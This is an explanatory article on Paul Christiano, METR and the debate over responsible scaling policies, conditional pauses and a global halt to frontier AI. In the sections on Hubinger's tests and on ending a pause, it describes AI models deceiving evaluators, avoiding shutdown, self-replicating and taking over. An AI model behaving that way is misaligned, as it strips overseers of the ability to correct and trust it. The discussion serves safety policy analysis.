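# Paul Christiano and METR on conditional pauses and a global halt to frontier AI

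## Why did Paul Christiano doubt that the world would refrain from building powerful AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Some researchers think a future frontier system could escape human control and permanently take power from people. They have long disagreed about whether developers should stop before that point, and whether anyone could make all of them stop. Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, has taken part in this dispute as both a researcher and a government official.

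The proposals differ in who stops and what triggers the stop. Under a global halt, which Christiano calls a global pause, every country would enforce a stop to frontier AI development without waiting for a test to show danger. Under a conditional pause, a developer keeps building until a specified danger sign appears, stops if the matching protections are not ready, and resumes once they are. Responsible scaling policies, which AI companies began to publish in 2023, contain promises of this kind. In a unilateral pause, one company or group of countries stops while others continue. A conditional pause can also be unilateral, since a company that makes a conditional promise alone may end up pausing alone.

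### Christiano, ARC and METR

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. His best-known work there was on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works mainly on the theory of alignment.

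ARC also included a more practical project, ARC Evals, which tested whether the newest models could do dangerous things. Beth Barnes ran it, and Christiano and Holden Karnofsky advised. An early version of its website described a small team that worked largely apart from the rest of ARC, had not yet finished an evaluation it considered authoritative, and was unsure whether it would try to set safety standards. By late 2023 ARC Evals was publishing the case for responsible scaling policies and planning to leave ARC. That December it became an independent nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). According to METR's *Paul Christiano* page, he served as a technical advisor and board member but no longer has any affiliation with the group, so his positions can't be inferred from METR's recent ones, or the reverse.

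Christiano joined the U.S. government in April 2024. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* introduced him as the institute's head of AI safety, who would design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities relevant to national security. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christiano lists his current posts as executive director of ARC, to which he returned in August 2026, and technical advisor at CAISI.

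On 9 September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices at both the nonprofit and the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he joined both organisations' boards, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer at the company. In his government work, he recuses himself from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

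In June 2022, when Christiano set out his views on whether the world would hold back from building powerful AI, he was running ARC and held none of these government or board positions. He was responding to someone more pessimistic than himself.

### Yudkowsky's case that restraint only buys time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, published *AGI Ruin* on 5 June 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Yudkowsky argued in 43 numbered points that, on the current path, the first sufficiently powerful AGI would almost certainly kill everyone.

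Yudkowsky's fourth point was that people cannot just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. As the algorithms improve, developers need less of the world's computing power to reach the same capability, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a system that could destroy the world. He supposed that five other actors would get there within two years of the leader. If the most powerful developers all held back together, they would postpone the deadline without removing it, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely across the whole Earth. He saw little sign of even that partial restraint, since the leaders of some large laboratories, such as Facebook AI Research, openly scorned the whole subject.

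He concluded from this that the leading laboratory would need to carry out a "pivotal act", one very large action, taken with the help of a powerful AI, that prevents everyone else from building a lethal system. His usual example was burning all the GPUs in the world. He said that he did not advocate this and meant it only to convey roughly how much power the task required. He thought a system too weak to be dangerous would not be enough, because a competitor would build the dangerous one some months later.

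### Where Christiano agreed

Christiano replied two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He says he stated most of the disagreements without argument, and the agreements are hardly longer. The post is good evidence of what he believed but contains little proof that he was right.

Several of the agreements concern whether governments and companies will act in time. Christiano thought that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, and that people would probably not reach a strong consensus about this until such systems already posed a meaningful existential risk each year (a risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). On this view, there may be no warning that everyone recognizes while there is still time to respond.

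Other items on the list help explain why. Companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it. People who think about AI accidents tend to shift their attention to risks that feel more realistic and less like science fiction, which are much less likely to be existential. He expected AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable in years rather than decades, with a real chance of months, and negotiating a treaty could easily take longer than that.

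Even if consensus did arrive, Christiano saw "a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way". He called it wishful thinking to look at a story of disaster and assume that people would not let it happen. He wrote that humanity can mess up even very basic challenges, especially new ones.

Christiano thought that refraining from building powerful AI would be "a difficult policy problem" because it would take cooperation between rival states. In his view, such cooperation has often failed even when nobody doubted the stakes and the pressure to defect was much smaller. A country that defects, by continuing to build while others hold back, may gain an economic or military lead, and every country knows that the others face the same temptation. AI is a harder case because people dispute the danger and the rewards of defecting are larger. Christiano did not name any of the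 earlier failures, so his comparison is hard to check.

In 2019, Christiano was 50-50 on whether humanity would "rise to the challenge" when a new problem carried very large stakes, which is a broader question than whether it would halt AI development. The COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence, but he did not say by how much.

Commenters on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* disagreed about how much can be learned about AI from the pandemic. One reader accepted Christiano's statement but also saw a decent chance of a productive response. Early government reactions to COVID had ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan, and this reader put the gap between a middling response and a good one at only one or two standard deviations. Another reader doubted that the comparison applied to AI. Some of the successful countries may have benefited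 from earlier experience with SARS, and nobody has comparable experience with AI. Countermeasures against a virus, such as good masks and closed borders, are also cheap compared with those against AI, and a virus cannot plan against the people fighting it. The first reader replied that governments kept or even expanded their power during COVID, whereas an AI that threatened the state itself might lead them to respond more seriously.

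Both readers had only one pandemic as evidence, and they did not resolve their disagreement. In a reply that is evidently his, Christiano told the more hopeful reader that they broadly agreed. He thought there was a good chance of failure but did not rule out a decent chance of success.

### Where he parted from Yudkowsky

Christiano thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. He argued that no single step has to be decisive, because AI systems that do what their developers intend could lower the danger in several ways. They could speed up alignment research. They could demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned system would be, which might help coordination by producing some of the agreement he otherwise expected to come too late. They could also use up "free energy", his term for the unclaimed opportunities that a rogue AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

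A reader objected to this last idea, arguing that people would not trust even a well-behaved AI to control their nuclear weapons systems and would hesitate to release defensive nanomachines across national borders. A rogue system would not be limited in these ways, so some of the free energy would remain for it to take. The objection does little to weaken the other two routes, research and demonstration, because they don't require anyone to break a law or cross a border.

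Christiano also objected on political grounds. Many of the acts that Yudkowsky discussed start with one laboratory gaining overwhelming hard power and using it to impose a fairly limited policy, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But a laboratory with that much power could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard a covert takeover would be, how strongly governments would respond to the possibility, and how toxic such a plan is. Preferring it to ordinary policy influence would require extreme confidence about how policy works. Christiano allowed that someone who knew far more about government than he did might have earned that confidence, but Yudkowsky did not seem to him to be such a person.

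Then comes the sentence in which he is most hopeful about policy. Persuading governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, he conceded, yet its probability seemed to him much higher than the overall probability of survival that Yudkowsky gave. The reasoning is a matter of simple bounds. If governments might adopt such a restriction, then

P(survival) ≥ P(restriction) × P(survival given restriction).

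If, for illustration, a restriction has a 10 per cent chance of happening and humanity would then have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, the overall chance of survival is at least 5 per cent. That is small but far above what Yudkowsky allowed. He gave no figure in *AGI Ruin*, but he thought current methods were not on course to achieve even an outcome short of near-certain death for everyone. He could reply that a restriction on computers may only delay the disaster while algorithms keep improving. The chance of survival given a restriction might then also be close to zero, and so would the lower bound. Christiano did not address that reply in the post.

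Much of this depends on how suddenly powerful AI arrives. Christiano expected AI systems to get gradually better at research, including AI research. He also expected that some systems would do visible harm or transform science before any could defeat humanity outright. That would give governments something to react to, whereas the sharp jumps Yudkowsky expected would give them very little.

The prospects for coordination also depend on timing. In another comment, evidently his, Christiano put the chance of a singularity, meaning runaway change driven by AI, at about 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. A reader replied that anyone who thought it 50 per cent likely by 2030 should expect governments to be less competent and attempts at coordination to be less successful.

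### Did both men think prevention infeasible?

People often summarise the exchange as if both men considered straightforward attempts to prevent powerful AI "unfeasible". That is how it appears in the AI-generated abstract for Christiano's post in one online bibliography. According to the same abstract, the two disagree about how imminent the danger is, with Christiano speaking of "years or even months" before powerful AGI appears. This is a misreading, because Christiano was describing the time from AI's first large impact to a transformed world, and he listed the point among his agreements.

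Christiano called prevention "difficult", so "unfeasible" misstates his view of that as well. He gave no probability for a halt, his 50-50 estimate was about humanity's response to large new problems in general, and he ranked ordinary policy work above the alternative that Yudkowsky preferred. "Unfeasible" comes closer to Yudkowsky's position in June 2022, although he too thought restraint would work if progress in chips and algorithms stopped completely everywhere. In March 2023 Yudkowsky began publicly calling for such a worldwide halt, which he had until then thought governments were very unlikely to adopt.

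In 2022, Christiano discussed a more limited stop. When a reader suggested that the plan was to hold back powerful AI until researchers had fixed the holes in their alignment methods, he replied that he would not say there was a plan. He said many people hoped to build enough agreement about the risk to delay the deployment of AGI by six months to two years "if things look risky", and some had thought about harder measures that might delay it for much longer.

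## What is a conditional pause, and how was it meant to work?

In September 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which proposed a way for developers to decide in advance when they would stop. METR credits Christiano with much of the proposal's content and design. In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer writes down which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would pause. Protective measures are the security, usage restrictions, monitoring and alignment work that keep a dangerous capability from causing harm.

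### The ARC Evals proposal

ARC Evals thought a good policy should have five parts. The "limits" are the test results that would show that further scaling is unsafe, or might well be. The "protections" are the current measures the developer relies on to prevent a catastrophe. "Evaluation" covers the procedures for catching early signs that a model is nearing a limit. The "response" is what the developer will do if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, including whether it is prepared to pause. "Accountability" covers how outsiders can check that the developer follows the policy, and how the developer can change it without haste or secrecy.

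The group's main example was biological weapons. Suppose a test shows that a new model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. The developer must then ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get this help from the model. It must also be confident that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a copy without any restrictions.

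If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it may continue development but must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot secure the weights, it must protect them as well as it can and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. A developer that solves both problems may keep offering the model, which could be very useful for medical research.

ARC Evals also considered models that can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. If such a model were developed too early, the developer might confine it to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both. Sufficient protection against an AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so quickly lead to one that could, might require basic scientific advances whose timing is unpredictable. ARC Evals wrote that in that case a policy might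 commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

ARC Evals hoped a conditional pause would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops only where danger appears. ARC Evals admitted that this accuracy was far from assured, since the science was very new and nobody could be sure of finding tests that gave early warning without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient, and saw them as practice for audits and regulation. In October 2023 it edited the text to make clear that such policies were not meant to replace regulation or a reliable global pause.

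A policy like this could also backfire if cautious developers slowed down while reckless ones raced ahead. ARC Evals therefore suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue past its own limits if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments to limit scaling by everyone, itself included. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities, though not necessarily the public, that it was invoking the clause, that its scaling was no longer safe, and that its own systems were among those posing an immediate risk of catastrophe. Under this clause, a developer's commitment to pause depends partly on what its rivals do, but it must still test its models and be candid about the results.

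### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had adopted a policy of this kind a week earlier, with substantial advice from ARC Evals. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the protective measures required at each level of capability. These levels loosely follow the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. Models at that level show early signs of dangerous capabilities, but the information they provide is either available through a search engine or too unreliable to be of much use.

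A model could reach ASL-3 in either of two ways. The first was to substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had no numerical threshold for this yet and was still working out with biosecurity experts what to measure. The second was to show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to test this with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple computer worm that spreads to almost undefended machines. A model would pass a task by succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and would reach ASL-3 by passing half of the tasks. Anthropic would also count anything a model could do after extra work costing less than 1 per cent as much as its original training, because a thief could cheaply remove its safety training.

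Anthropic had to meet separate conditions for training ASL-3 models and for deploying them, much as in the bioweapons example. Before training, it had to make its security strong enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Before deployment, world-class experts had to try and fail to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

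Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, to avoid passing a threshold unnoticed. It aimed to have the tests trigger at about one-sixth of the level of real concern. If a test triggers at a level T, the danger begins at about 6T. A model that falls just short of T in one test can reach about 4T before the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for training to continue while the testers work. This margin exists only if Anthropic judged the sixfold buffer correctly and if capabilities rise fairly smoothly with compute.

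If a test triggered and the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic could activate them and continue. Otherwise it had to pause training and analyse the model. If the model was close to the next level, training could resume only once Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company could also conclude that the test had been too cautious, write new tests and continue with its board's approval. Anthropic would decide for itself whether a test result was a false alarm, even though it stood to lose money from a pause.

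Still, Anthropic treated the promise as serious. It pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and it expected the ASL-3 requirements to become difficult constraints within a year or two. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Anthropic had not written the rules for ASL-4. It promised to define that level before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and compared the approach to building an airplane while flying it. It initially guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, or might be able to replicate in the real world and avoid shutdown unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Developers would then need positive evidence that the model would not try to undermine their safety measures.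 When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) acknowledged that getting this evidence might depend on solving open research problems.

Anthropic's position on competitors was stricter than that of ARC Evals. It wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine substantially loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. It would first consult governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on competitors.

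### Hubinger's argument that these policies are pauses

Evan Hubinger published *RSPs are pauses done right* on 14 October 2023. He wanted people campaigning for a pause to campaign for RSPs instead. Hubinger was a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, and he had earlier spent three years at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Hubinger's plan relies on two kinds of test. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copying itself to other machines. A safety evaluation tests whether it would try, for example by persuading people not to shut it down. Hubinger thought developers could already do capability evaluations reliably, with careful engineering and fine-tuning (extra training that gets the model to attempt the task). He said nobody yet knew how to do reliable safety evaluations. One difficulty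 is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims.

He described one way things could go well, without predicting that they would. Companies first promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet stated targets for safety, alignment and security. While models are still weak, the case for their safety rests mainly on capability evaluations showing that they could not carry out a takeover. For models that might be capable of one, the companies say openly that they do not yet know what evidence of safety would be enough. Governments then turn the voluntary system into binding law. Meanwhile, researchers learn to test whether developers understand a model's internal workings well enough to rule out deception, and governments make that test compulsory for the most dangerous models.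 A company that fails it cannot keep scaling, so it has to move resources into understanding its models.

Hubinger began with companies partly because people give up future profits more readily than present ones, and the strictest conditions would apply only to future models. He also thought governments were very good at dealing with an industry in which 80 per cent of companies had accepted safety standards and the rest were going ahead without them. He called voluntary commitments historically one of the most effective ways to shape regulation, but gave no example of an industry where they had worked this way.

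His central argument was that anyone who asks for a pause presumably has a resumption condition in mind, and should campaign to have it written into an RSP. A resumption condition is the stated test that a developer must meet before its pause ends. He sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop and so had no such condition, but he did not think a stop was realistic yet, because companies and governments would have to give up too much present value and because it was not tied to visible risks. He thought even these people would do best to campaign for RSPs, with thresholds "that are essentially impossible to meet".

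One commenter defended the March 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause for at least six months. Hubinger asked when that pause would end. The commenter granted that the criteria for ending it might well resemble RSPs, but wanted the halt to begin immediately and last until countries had widely accepted such policies. Because this proposal specifies when development could resume, Hubinger's argument does not rule out an immediate halt. To reject one, he has to rely on his other claim, that it was politically infeasible.

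### Dangers nobody has thought of

Joe Collman, commenting on *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that developers need strong evidence that there is no catastrophic problem they have failed to imagine, as well as tests for every danger anyone has imagined. If they can't estimate the risk of such a problem, he thought, they should pause until they can. He expected policies to leave this requirement out because nobody knew how to write a test for it.

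Hubinger agreed about the danger and said it was why he put his hopes in tests of understanding. A developer that had to show it understood its model thoroughly would know about problems its other tests had missed. Such tests would have met Collman's objection, but they did not exist in 2023.

The objection also applies to capability evaluations. Hubinger called them mostly a solved problem in theory, but a commenter replied that testers would have to draw out a model's abilities as well as any method people might invent later. Anthropic wrote in its policy that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, which supports the commenter. Hubinger accepted that his method could fail if capabilities jumped very abruptly, as Yudkowsky expected, but he thought that unlikely.

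Collman's proposed remedies would have made a pause much more likely. He wanted developers to define the higher safety levels immediately, because if they waited they might choose whatever standards they could meet by then. Where developers couldn't set precise conditions, he wanted "unreasonably conservative" defaults that they could relax only after an outside review. He wanted each policy to say that pauses could be very long. He also wanted each company to publish one version it would follow alone and a stricter one it would follow under an international agreement, to show how far competition was lowering its standards.

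Hubinger thought antitrust law at the time prevented companies from agreeing on such terms among themselves. He also feared that any test of understanding written in 2023 would be easy to game. One commenter suggested avoiding this problem with a policy that required such a test without describing it, and named outside researchers who would have to approve it. That would at least prevent a company from choosing the test by itself.

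### Measurable criteria and the end of a pause

Another commenter, aysja, thought Hubinger's demand for concreteness was dangerous. When people insist on measurable criteria before anyone understands the subject, aysja argued, researchers tend to measure what is easy, and the accumulating results make everyone feel safer than they should. aysja compared this with neuroscientists who study attention by recording reaction times and brain activity, but admit in private that they have no idea what attention is.

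Hubinger replied that he wanted concrete tests only for capabilities, where he thought they already worked, and wanted policies to be explicit about the missing safety tests. He thought it unfair to criticise his plan for relying on an unsolved problem, since every plan for a good outcome did so. Someone else answered that requiring critics to supply an alternative makes hidden assumptions harder to expose. Hubinger stated his assumption openly, so aysja's warning applies less to his post than to a government or company that copies the available tests and forgets the missing ones.

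The gap is most serious when it is time to end a pause. In the comments on *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that a stopping rule works only if nobody can game it, and that researchers could hardly even detect deceptive alignment. He added that developers might train their models to seem less dangerous until the models were powerful enough to take over.

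Two people discussed the problem further in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*. One suggested calling the policies "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which a company states when it would stop and when it would resume, but doubted that anyone could write a sound test for resuming. A test that works well on an ordinary model may fail once a company with billions of dollars at stake keeps adjusting its models until one passes. The other speaker thought good tests for reaching ASL-3 and ASL-4 were possible, but agreed that benchmarks for moving forward again were "very tricky". Both saw about a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would produce its missing ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, assuming that no model reached ASL-3 first. Hubinger later pointed out that Anthropic had specified ASL-4 thresholds and tested Claude Opus 4 against them before releasing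 it.

Hubinger proposed leaving the resumption condition for takeover-capable models blank until researchers knew what it should be. The pause becomes indefinite if regulators treat a blank condition as a prohibition. If companies may instead write the condition when they reach it, they can choose a test they expect to pass.

### The missing statement of tolerable risk

Siméon Campos, who had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, compared the new policies with ordinary risk management. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he explained that an organisation normally begins by stating the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and reduces the risks until they fall within its limit. American regulators,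 for instance, require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years.

ARC Evals and Anthropic had instead started from particular capabilities. Anthropic wrote, for example, that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive in the real world by itself. Campos asked whether this meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand, and doubted that Anthropic could demonstrate one in a thousand. Without a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that suffers an accident managed its risks badly or was unlucky. The next version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the 2023 policy as a promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but in 2023 the company had given no probability that it considered acceptable.

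Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Some put it above 1 per cent, and the highest answer was 5 per cent. An informal survey of acquaintances is poor evidence for the size of the risk. He proposed a more rigorous method, in which independent forecasters would estimate the yearly chance that a given country steals an ASL-3 model, and then the chance that the theft leads to a bioweapon or a major cyberattack. A company could multiply the two and compare the result with a stated limit.

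He also criticized the competitor clause, which he called the "white knight clause", because every leading developer considers itself responsible and could find a reason to use it. He thought the duty to inform state authorities would deter little if those authorities had already failed to act. He gave Anthropic credit for adopting only a weaker version.

Hubinger replied the next day that he agreed the current policies were insufficient, and in another comment he wrote that Anthropic's conditions for pausing were clear but not enough to prevent existential risk. He saw the real disagreement as whether a modest law now would make a stronger one easier to pass later. He believed it would, because AI's growing economic impact would keep giving governments new occasions to legislate. Campos expected companies to push for a weak version, policymakers to accept it, and dangerous systems to arrive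 before anyone could revise it. Neither offered evidence on how quickly governments strengthen such laws. A reader who reviewed Hubinger's post in early 2025 doubted that binding American rules would come soon enough.

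## If a global halt would be safer, why did Christiano advocate conditional pauses?

Christiano published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* on 24 October 2023, after several people asked him how responsible scaling policies (RSPs) related to regulation and to a pause. He believed that a global halt would reduce the risk of catastrophe more than even very good RSPs would, if it lasted, was enforced effectively everywhere, and covered computing hardware as well as training. But he expected a halt to be costly and hard to achieve, so he did not want it to be the only option.

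### The argument for a second-best policy

Christiano thought developers were not ready for very powerful AI. In his view, they did not understand superhuman systems well enough to deploy them without considerable risk, and they lacked the security and internal controls even to train them safely. He wrote that if protective measures never improved, the only question would be when to pause. He thought that in an ideal world, the safest course would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared.

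He still thought a company or country could justify continuing AI development, because the current risk was low enough, as long as it had a good plan for detecting and responding to increasing risk. An RSP would make that plan public, so outsiders could argue that it was inadequate. In the comments, he said he saw a small but real risk even below ASL-3, the level at which Anthropic's stricter measures began. He would have voted for a lower threshold, or for stronger protections around any system bigger than LLaMA, which Meta had released earlier that year. But he was not the median voter, so he would state his view and then look for a workable compromise.

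Christiano's case for conditional pauses was mostly political. Governments did not share his priorities, and he thought a global halt was unlikely "without much clearer evidence of serious risk". Like ARC Evals, he expected a conditional pause to attract broader support.

Christiano did not think companies' promises were enough. He thought the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer, and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He expected RSPs to make such regulation easier by giving officials existing practices to examine and by making serious precautions seem legitimate. He would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had thought they would make regulation harder. He said he was not an expert on this and was relying partly on the impressions of people who knew more about policy.

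One commenter doubted that regulation could work without global policing, arguing that China would not comply and that inspectors could get the access they needed only if someone threatened nuclear escalation or a complete economic blockade. Another replied that governments have some leverage because they can offer access to advanced chips in return for regulation and international verification. This commenter also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, because China gains from building a working bomb but nobody gains from building an AI that escapes control. A government that believed in the danger would therefore have its own reason to stop. That argument depends on governments first coming to believe in the danger, which is the step Christiano thought was missing.

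Christiano did not describe how a global halt would operate. Researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute later proposed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping current, safe applications available, and would last until development could proceed without risks such as human extinction.

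### Why a Western pause on training might not help

Christiano was much less sure about a unilateral pause in which Western countries stopped large training runs but chip production continued. He called its effects on catastrophic risk "more ambiguous". Development might move to countries with laxer rules. The pause might also create a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates during the pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends.

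Suppose the number of AI chips doubles every year and a ban on larger training runs lasts three years. When the ban ends, developers have 2³ = 8 times as many chips and can scale up training eightfold in one jump. Without the ban, they would have doubled the scale each year, and people would have had time to study the models at each stage. If better training methods also double what each chip can achieve every year, the jump is 8 × 8 = 64-fold. Stopping chip production as well would reduce it to eightfold, all from better methods.

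In this extreme case, AI is as capable at the end of the third year as it would have been with no ban. Researchers have gained three years in which nobody ran the larger models, but they have lost the chance to learn from the models in between.

A commenter replied that the overhang argument was poorly grounded. Investment in chips grows because laboratories keep scaling their models, so a ban on scaling would also slow chip production. If the ban cut growth in the number of chips from 100 per cent a year to 20 per cent, the hardware part of the jump after three years would be a factor of about 1.7 (1.2³) instead of 8 (2³). The commenter added that AI Impacts, a research group, had looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found none. This may be weak evidence, because governments have probably seldom restricted the use of a technology while its main input kept getting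 cheaper. The point about investment is stronger, although companies would still buy chips to run the models they already had.

Christiano thought that if Western governments shared his view of the risk, they should already be adopting domestic rules that would often cause temporary pauses, rather than waiting for a treaty. They might require additional protective measures before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones. Some of these measures, such as major improvements in information security or risk evaluation, could take a fairly long time. Governments might also limit how fast the effective computing power used in training could grow, to give society time to adapt and reduce the risk of surprises.

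A long pause under the first kind of rule could also produce an overhang, which Christiano did not discuss. The limit on growth would help because it would still apply after a pause. If training could only double each year, developers would need three years to use up the eightfold increase in chips.

### The tenfold claim

Christiano believed that a very good RSP, if developers implemented it effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. He expected that strong signs of dangerous capabilities would appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause. He mainly worried about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

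A simple model shows how much this asks for. Let *R* be the risk without any policy, *d* the share of potential catastrophes for which tests give a warning in time, and *m* the share of those warnings that people act on successfully. Then

remaining risk = *R* × (1 − *d* × *m*).

Cutting the risk tenfold requires *d* × *m* to be 0.9, for example with both at about 95 per cent. If tests detect 90 per cent of dangers but people deal with only half of those detected, 55 per cent of the risk remains, so the reduction is less than twofold.

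In the comments, Christiano said that standards would need to classify a system as "unsafe" in more than 90 per cent of the cases where it really was. His tenfold figure reflected the chance of getting evidence before a catastrophe, assuming very good implementation. In the model, he put *d* at about 0.9 and assumed that *m* was close to 1. The figure therefore leaves out people's failure to manage dangers after they had appeared, which he wrote was the source of almost all of the risk.

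He also said he was "absolutely imagining" international coordination to regulate AI, with export controls on countries that lagged behind. He thought this would still take significantly less political will than a moratorium at the time, though he acknowledged that people could disagree. So the tenfold claim was not an estimate of what companies could achieve through voluntary promises. He thought Anthropic's first policy meaningfully reduced risk, but he didn't say by how much.

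The forecaster Eli Lifland found the claim "wild". He thought the outcome depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, and that the difficulty is probably outside the narrow range where a few more years of work would decide it. He expected even nearly perfect tests to produce a pause of a few years at most. Countries might leave a longer pause, and people could keep improving models whose weights were already public.

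Christiano replied that a very good policy would require a much longer pause if alignment was extremely difficult. He thought a world that had halted a $10 trillion industry for years over safety would be putting in far more effort than usual, perhaps a thousand times the low end. If even that failed, he saw a significant chance, perhaps 50 per cent, that the world could hold off for many years, until other technologies or institutions changed the situation. Lifland at first doubted that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove much more than 5 per cent of the risk, but after more thought he said about 20 per cent seemed reasonable.

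Another commenter suggested that regulation can have very large effects, and would not have been surprised if rules on nuclear power, medicines or workplace safety had produced tenfold reductions. The commenter cited a Wikipedia figure that put the rate of fatal workplace accidents about 17 times lower in the Netherlands than in the United States, but did not know how much of the difference came from regulation. Lifland withdrew his argument that policies rarely have such large effects and raised his estimate for very good RSPs from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25.

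Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, came closer to Christiano. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* he thought a fivefold reduction was "pretty doable", but he started from a higher level of risk. The starting level matters because, in Christiano's example, a tenfold reduction from 10 per cent still leaves a 1 per cent risk, and Christiano considered it reasonable to complain that a company causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not "responsible". The table compares these estimates for starting risks of 10 and 60 per cent.

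| Estimate for very good RSPs | Reduction factor | Left of a 10% risk | Left of a 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 10 | 1% | 6% |
| Greenblatt | 5 | 2% | 12% |
| Lifland, revised | 1.25 | 8% | 48% |
| Lifland, initial | 1.15 | 8.7% | 52% |

The 60 per cent figure comes from Lifland. He forecast that a strong international treaty, if it came into force, would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from about 60 to about 50 per cent. This is a factor of 1.2, slightly less than his revised factor for very good RSPs. He was therefore as sceptical of a treaty as of conditional pauses, and he disagreed with Christiano mainly about whether more time and effort would solve alignment. In March 2026 he noted that he no longer agreed with the treaty forecast, but he didn't give a new figure.

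### Did supporters of RSPs hide what they wanted?

RSP supporters had spent weeks explaining the policies before Christiano publicly compared them with a global halt. Akash, a commenter on Hubinger's post, feared that policymakers would come to see RSPs too favourably. Akash would have been more sympathetic if supporters had said that a moratorium or a licensing system would be great, and that RSPs might be useful in the meantime. Instead, ARC Evals seemed to Akash to portray supporters of a moratorium as unrealistic extremists. Akash also argued that the chance of strong policy depends partly on what influential groups say about it, so repeatedly calling a moratorium unrealistic makes it less realistic.

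Christiano chose his policy partly by predicting what governments would accept, but his own advocacy could affect what they accept, which is a problem for his reasoning. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* told him that he was among the most influential voices on the subject and should not settle for a compromise before trying to change officials' minds.

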